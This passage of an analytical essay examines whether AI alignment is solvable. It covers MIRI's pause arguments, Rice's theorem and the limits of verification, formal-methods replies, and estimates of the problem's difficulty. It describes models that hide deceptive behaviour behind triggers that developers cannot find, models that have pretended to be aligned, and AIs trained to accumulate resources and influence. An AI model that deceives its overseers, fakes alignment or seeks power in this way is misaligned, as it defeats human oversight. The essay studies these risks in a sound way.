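On MIRI's premises, a two-year delay would give everyone two more years to live but achieve almost nothing as preparation. Thirty years of research alone would not achieve much either, so the case for a long halt depends on continuing it until something else changes, such as the people doing the research. On the critic's figures, a two-year delay would halve the risk, and later years would reduce it by less. If a safe superintelligence would prevent 60 million deaths a year, then after about six years of delay, another year would cause more deaths than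 it prevented.

Altman's aim does not depend on either column. Even if alignment made no progress, societies could use a year to repair vulnerable software or prepare for new kinds of crime. A short delay is more useful for that work than for the search for a theory of minds.

MIRI has a reason to welcome the July statement, even though the statement alone gains no time. MIRI's proposed path to its treaty begins with research on verification and limited information sharing between the United States and China, followed by joint tests of ways to check compliance. A two-year pause would require much of the same equipment and many of the same inspectors as a thirty-year pause.

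## Whether alignment can be solved at all

If alignment has no solution, halting AI development until one is found would mean halting it forever, and more time and retries would not help. MIRI dismisses this possibility when it says that people would solve the problem given enough time and attempts. Some critics think MIRI concedes too much, since nobody has shown that a solution exists.

### The missing proof

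Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is probably the best known of these critics. In *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy 2020), he writes that he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that people can control a highly capable AI, in principle or in practice. He adds that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class of unsolvable problems before they try to solve it. When he looked for discussions of whether control is possible, he found mostly personal opinions on both sides.

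One of the opinions he quotes is an earlier version of the concession. Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and "no penalty for failing at it", because the problems researchers had met so far seemed to be of limited complexity and "non-magical". In 2022 he allowed 100 years, and on Bankless he gave a figure of 50.

Yampolskiy's demand for a proof that alignment is solvable is stricter than what engineers usually face. For example, nobody proved that a neural network could hold a conversation before someone built one that could. But he is right that without a proof or a working example, the claim remains a judgement.

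He concludes that the control problem is not solvable, and this conclusion depends heavily on his standard. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He considers only the hardest case, an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and holds that partial safety does not exist where extinction is possible. He says people can at best hope for safer AI, never for AI that is 100 percent safe.

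Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty of controlling AI with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym, because exercise would be good for them. The passenger decides less as the car becomes wiser. Yampolskiy argues that people who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, and people who hand it over are no longer in charge, so neither choice provides both control and safety.

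Yudkowsky's weak sense of alignment, in which a very powerful AI does something useful and probably leaves people alive, requires much less than Yampolskiy's test. An AI that carried out one decisive task, ignored every later order and harmed nobody would meet Yudkowsky's standard but fail Yampolskiy's. Yampolskiy himself writes that losing control to AI does not necessarily mean an existential catastrophe.

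### Problems that nobody could have solved

Another critic compares two of Yudkowsky's remarks. In 2008 he wrote that a problem that seems impossible may seem less so after a year or five of study. In 2022 he wrote that he was making no claim in *AGI Ruin*, his list of lethal difficulties, about what is impossible in principle. The critic asks whether the fourteen years between the remarks made alignment look easier or only revealed more sub-problems for which researchers have at best partial solutions. That long list of unsolved difficulties suggests the latter.

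The critic sees no essential difference between testing one design for a safe AI after another and testing one perpetual motion machine after another. Inventors spent centuries on perpetual motion machines, and mathematicians spent even longer trying to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, both of which are impossible. In September 1930 David Hilbert, who had spent decades trying to secure the foundations of mathematics, declared that "We must know. We will know!" The day before, Kurt Gödel had announced a result that made Hilbert's programme impossible.

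Unlimited retries don't help if a problem has no solution. In the earlier model, each failure raises the next attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, and people succeed within a century 97 percent of the time. But the model assumes that a solution exists. Someone who is only 80 percent sure of that should lower the figure to about 78 percent. MIRI's concession can't be evidence that alignment is solvable, because it assumes so too.

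The formal arguments against alignment mostly rule out a perfect result under strict conditions, and that kind of impossibility may matter little in practice. They resemble Pierre Wantzel's 1837 proof that no one can trisect every angle exactly with a compass and an unmarked ruler. The ancient Greeks could do it with a marked ruler, and even the permitted tools allow an approximation as close as one likes. The impossibility of perpetual motion is more serious, because no machine can produce even slightly more energy than it receives.

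### What Rice's theorem rules out

The main formal argument begins with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another program that obtains a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite.

The argument then moves from finishing to safety. Say that a program is safe if it never issues a lethal command.

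1. Suppose that someone has a checker that correctly says, for every program, whether it is safe.
2. Take any program *M* and ask whether it will ever finish.
3. Write a new program *T* that runs *M* privately and, if *M* finishes, issues a lethal command.
4. If *M* runs forever, *T* never reaches the command, so *T* is safe. If *M* finishes, *T* is unsafe.
5. The checker's verdict on *T* therefore reveals whether *M* finishes. Turing proved that no program can reveal this for every *M*, so the checker cannot exist.

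Henry Gordon Rice published the general version in 1953. It covers every property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have it and others don't. Safety, honesty and obedience would all qualify, however people defined them.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, used the theorem in a June 2022 comment on dangers he thought Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* had left out. Many researchers hope that interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a neural network, will let them identify safe networks. Hubinger wrote that no such tool can work in general, even with complete access to a network's mechanism. The proof above shows why, since the checker fails even though it can inspect every line of *T*.

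He also argued that developers cannot rule out deception by searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour. For example, a network might misbehave only when its input contains the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. The network could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them might take its developers longer than the age of the universe.

Rice's theorem rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows tests that sometimes return "don't know", as well as proofs about particular programs. Yampolskiy grants that people can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code. An AI can also be safe even if no one can prove it, and being safe is enough for alignment in the weak sense.

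The theorem also concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. If a machine's memory is finite, a checker could in principle go through every state it can reach, but a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Proofs about real neural networks therefore need shortcuts, which are hard to find in the worst case.

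### One system that people can check

Hubinger qualified his comment, adding that researchers may still be able to check a feature of a network's mechanism that guarantees the behaviour they want. Another reader of *AGI Ruin* concluded that universal rules for making any AI safe are unpromising, but that looking for specific mechanisms people can see to be safe is worthwhile.

The idea is familiar from ordinary engineering. Suppose a complicated program calculates the dose for a medical pump, and its last step replaces any result above 10 millilitres with 10. If that step cannot be bypassed, nobody needs to understand the rest of the program to know that the pump will never give more than 10 millilitres. A program also preserves a property if every part of it does.

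In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. But they argue that engineers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They therefore think alignment should come from an AI's architecture rather than being imposed on a model after training. They also want every AI to halt after a finite number of steps.

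In 2009 an Australian team did something similar on a small scale, proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, which the team had designed with the proof in mind, and took roughly 20 person-years. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody designed with a proof in mind. No one knows how to write "does not kill everyone" as a condition on a program's output either, because whether an output kills people depends on what happens in the world afterwards. According to Großmann, who discusses the idea below, a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI would add a mathematical model of the world to fill this gap, but its guarantee would be only as good as that model.

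Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues have solved only part of the problem. He agrees that people can, in principle, verify a fixed system at one moment. But he expects a real AGI to rewrite itself, so a guarantee would have to cover whatever it becomes next. He treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide in general whether a safe program will have a safe successor. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer truly general.

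The engineers' reply works here too. An AI could make only the changes that come with a proof of safety and reject all others, including many harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as giving up some generality, which is a real loss but may be acceptable. He also argues that an AI able to supervise an AGI would itself be an AGI and need its own supervisor. But a program that checks formal proofs can be a few hundred lines long, even when the system that found the proofs is far more complicated.

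### Solving alignment once and for all

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann 2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence quotes MIRI's demand that AI development stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He thinks MIRI mistakes a continuing task for a problem that people can solve once before they resume development.

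One of his reasons is that the target of alignment changes. People disagree about values, societies change their minds, and AI systems may influence those changes. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer in 2000, doing what its makers wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, someone who judged alignment by results would have to say that the AI had been misaligned all along.

He also argues that no one can guarantee good behaviour in every situation an AI may meet, and that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Finally, he argues that well-behaved individual systems may form a badly behaved group. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which organisations of AI agents achieved their business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the experiments he cites showed that the individual agents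 were perfectly aligned to begin with.

His argument about moving targets has little force against the weak sense of alignment, because people have never disagreed much about whether an AI should kill everyone. Rare failures matter more, but their total risk does not have to approach certainty. If an AI's first modification has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it lethal, and each later one is half as risky as the one before, the total never exceeds 1 in 500. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out a low total risk over many rounds of self-modification. That is much harder than ruling out certainty that the AI will stay safe.

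Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow, well-defined alignment problems under restricted conditions, and that the mathematical limits he cites describe the worst case. He concludes that waiting for a complete solution could delay work on making institutions more resilient. This is a good reason to do that work now, but it does not show that a superintelligence would be safe to build without a solution.

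The critic who compares AI to perpetual motion makes an argument that does apply to alignment in the weak sense, at least over long periods. A self-sufficient AI would have to maintain and replace its own hardware. The critic expects parts to spread if they happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them persist, whatever the AI intends, much as natural selection favours organisms that reproduce. Machines need very different conditions from human bodies. Making a silicon chip, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400°C. The critic thinks an AI could not detect and correct all of these effects, so the planet would eventually become uninhabitable for people.

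The critic gives this reasoning informally and does not show that selection would outpace correction. An AI could copy its programs with almost no errors, so selection would have much less variation to act on than it has among animals. Even if the argument is right, it concerns a world that machines have run for a very long time. It does not rule out an AI that carries out one task and then shuts down, though the problem would remain for people who relied on AI forever afterwards.

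| Argument | Bearing on the weak sense | Bearing on stricter senses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved that control is possible | Leaves the question open | Leaves the question open |
| No test can judge the behaviour of every program | Little, since people need one safe system and not a general test | Rules out certifying arbitrary AIs |
| No lasting certificate exists for an AI that rewrites itself freely | Little, if the AI does one task and stops | Rules out guaranteed stability without limits on self-modification |
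| Human values conflict and change | Very little | Rules out a single permanent target |
| Rare failures add up | Serious if people run many dangerous systems | Serious |
| Machinery reshapes the planet for its own needs | Serious only over long periods, if correct | Serious, if correct |

### Why MIRI thinks a solution exists

Yudkowsky generally replies to claims of impossibility that they cover every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute them. Yampolskiy quotes him comparing those who make such claims to people who said that nobody could build a flying machine or reach the Moon. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling of not seeing any way to do something. When he used to call the problem impossible, he meant only the feeling.

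He also cites kind people, as he did on Bankless, to show that kind minds are possible. This is the strongest evidence MIRI offers, because such people exist. It doesn't show that a superintelligence could be kind, since no human has ever had that much power or rewritten their own mind. Even if a good design exists, people may not be able to find it, and MIRI's concession requires that they would find and recognise one within a century. Some sequence of ones and zeros may describe a perfectly safe superintelligence, but there are more sequences of just 300 digits than anyone could search.

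In December 2021, a member of MIRI's staff gave a fuller defence by publishing a list of reasons for optimism, first written for friends in 2018. The staff member warned that the list was one-sided, and was by then somewhat more pessimistic than when writing it. The list described alignment as a technical problem, a kind of problem that the staff member said humanity has a remarkably good record of solving. The staff member also argued that nobody yet knows enough about alignment to be confident that it is hopeless. In the discussion that followed, the same person wrote that, given enough time, people could achieve basically any practical goal in computer science, including the robust alignment of neural networks. *AGI Ruin* made a similar concession six months later.

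The most concrete item on the list concerned MIRI's own research. Its author wrote that MIRI had solved a surprising number of problems that other researchers had called impossible even in principle, and named four when a reader asked for examples:

- Logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.
- Löbian cooperation, in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate because each can prove that the other will.
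- Reflection in HOL, a way for a formal proof system to reason about systems like itself.
- Functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice for an agent whose decision procedure others may be able to predict or copy.

Löbian cooperation is the easiest of these to mistake for an impossibility. When two programs will each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it possible for both to find the proof and cooperate. The mistake is easy to make because each program's decision seems to depend on the other deciding first. The MIRI staff member thought that researchers often expect such results to be impossible because they overestimate what Gödel's theorems rule out.

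This is a useful warning, since people can also stretch Rice's theorem too far. But the list shows only that some confident verdicts of impossibility were wrong. It includes only cases where MIRI succeeded, so it can't show how many verdicts held up. Turing's and Gödel's impossibility results, for example, still stand. All four successes are also theoretical, and none of them makes a neural network safe. Logical induction, for instance, is far too slow for practical use. MIRI's record is therefore a reason not to rule alignment out, but a much weaker reason to expect that a century would be enough.

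### How hard the problem might be

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard alignment might be, on a scale labeled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Olah says his scale draws on Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), in which the company wrote that it was not confident the development of AI would go well. On the graph, Anthropic's view is most concentrated between steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak near impossible.

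MIRI rejects the last label but does not choose among the others. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) holds a view close to Anthropic's. He thinks current language models are pretty well aligned, and that if developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, the problem would lie between trivial and the steam engine. But he thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

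He explains that developers have not yet faced the hard parts. When people can read and judge a record of what an AI did, developers can find a fault, correct it and check again. They will lose this ability when AIs do things too complicated for anyone to follow. Models have already pretended to be aligned, but so far they have usually written their reasons where researchers could read them. Transformer reports that Jan Leike agrees the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman.

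Hubinger worries most about training AIs to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, as a company's chief executive does. Such training rewards an AI for gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would cause a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent. In 2025 he still regarded it as the greatest danger, because developers had done little training of this kind. He therefore wants researchers to deliberately create small models with the same kind of faults and practise on them.

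Another alignment researcher tried in 2026 to measure how much work the labels stand for, using rough estimates from AI chatbots.

| Project | Estimated work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 person-years | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million person-years | From the first rocket equation to the 1970s |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far, perhaps 6,000 to 60,000 in all | Since 1971, unfinished |
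| AI alignment and safety | 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far | Since 2001, unfinished |

The researcher then compared how far each project had progressed after the same amount of work. Steam engineers had put in about 10,000 person-years by the 1880s and had nearly finished. Rocket engineers reached that total around 1950, when they were still improving on captured German missiles. The researcher placed alignment between the two, guessed that it was 10 to 20 percent complete, and doubted that people would finish in time.

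The comparison is uneven because the steam engine figure counts only safety work, while the Apollo figure counts all work. Person-years are also a poor measure for P versus NP, since hiring more mathematicians isn't enough to solve it. If alignment mainly needs a few new ideas, as Yudkowsky's hope for a textbook of simple answers suggests, it may be more like P versus NP, even if it takes little work in total.

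Still, we can use the estimates to compare the labels with Yudkowsky's 50 or 100 years. If the 10,000 person-years in the middle of the range are 10 to 20 percent of the total, 40,000 to 90,000 remain, which would take a thousand full-time researchers 40 to 90 years. This is close to his figures, but partly by luck, since the researcher's full range gives anything from 14 to 243 years. A problem the size of Apollo would take a thousand people about 3,500 years, or about 9 years with the 400,000 people who worked on Apollo at its peak.

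None of these estimates separates how hard a problem is from how many times people can fail and try again. Engineers made steam boilers safe over two centuries of explosions, and after each one they could examine the wreckage and improve the next design.
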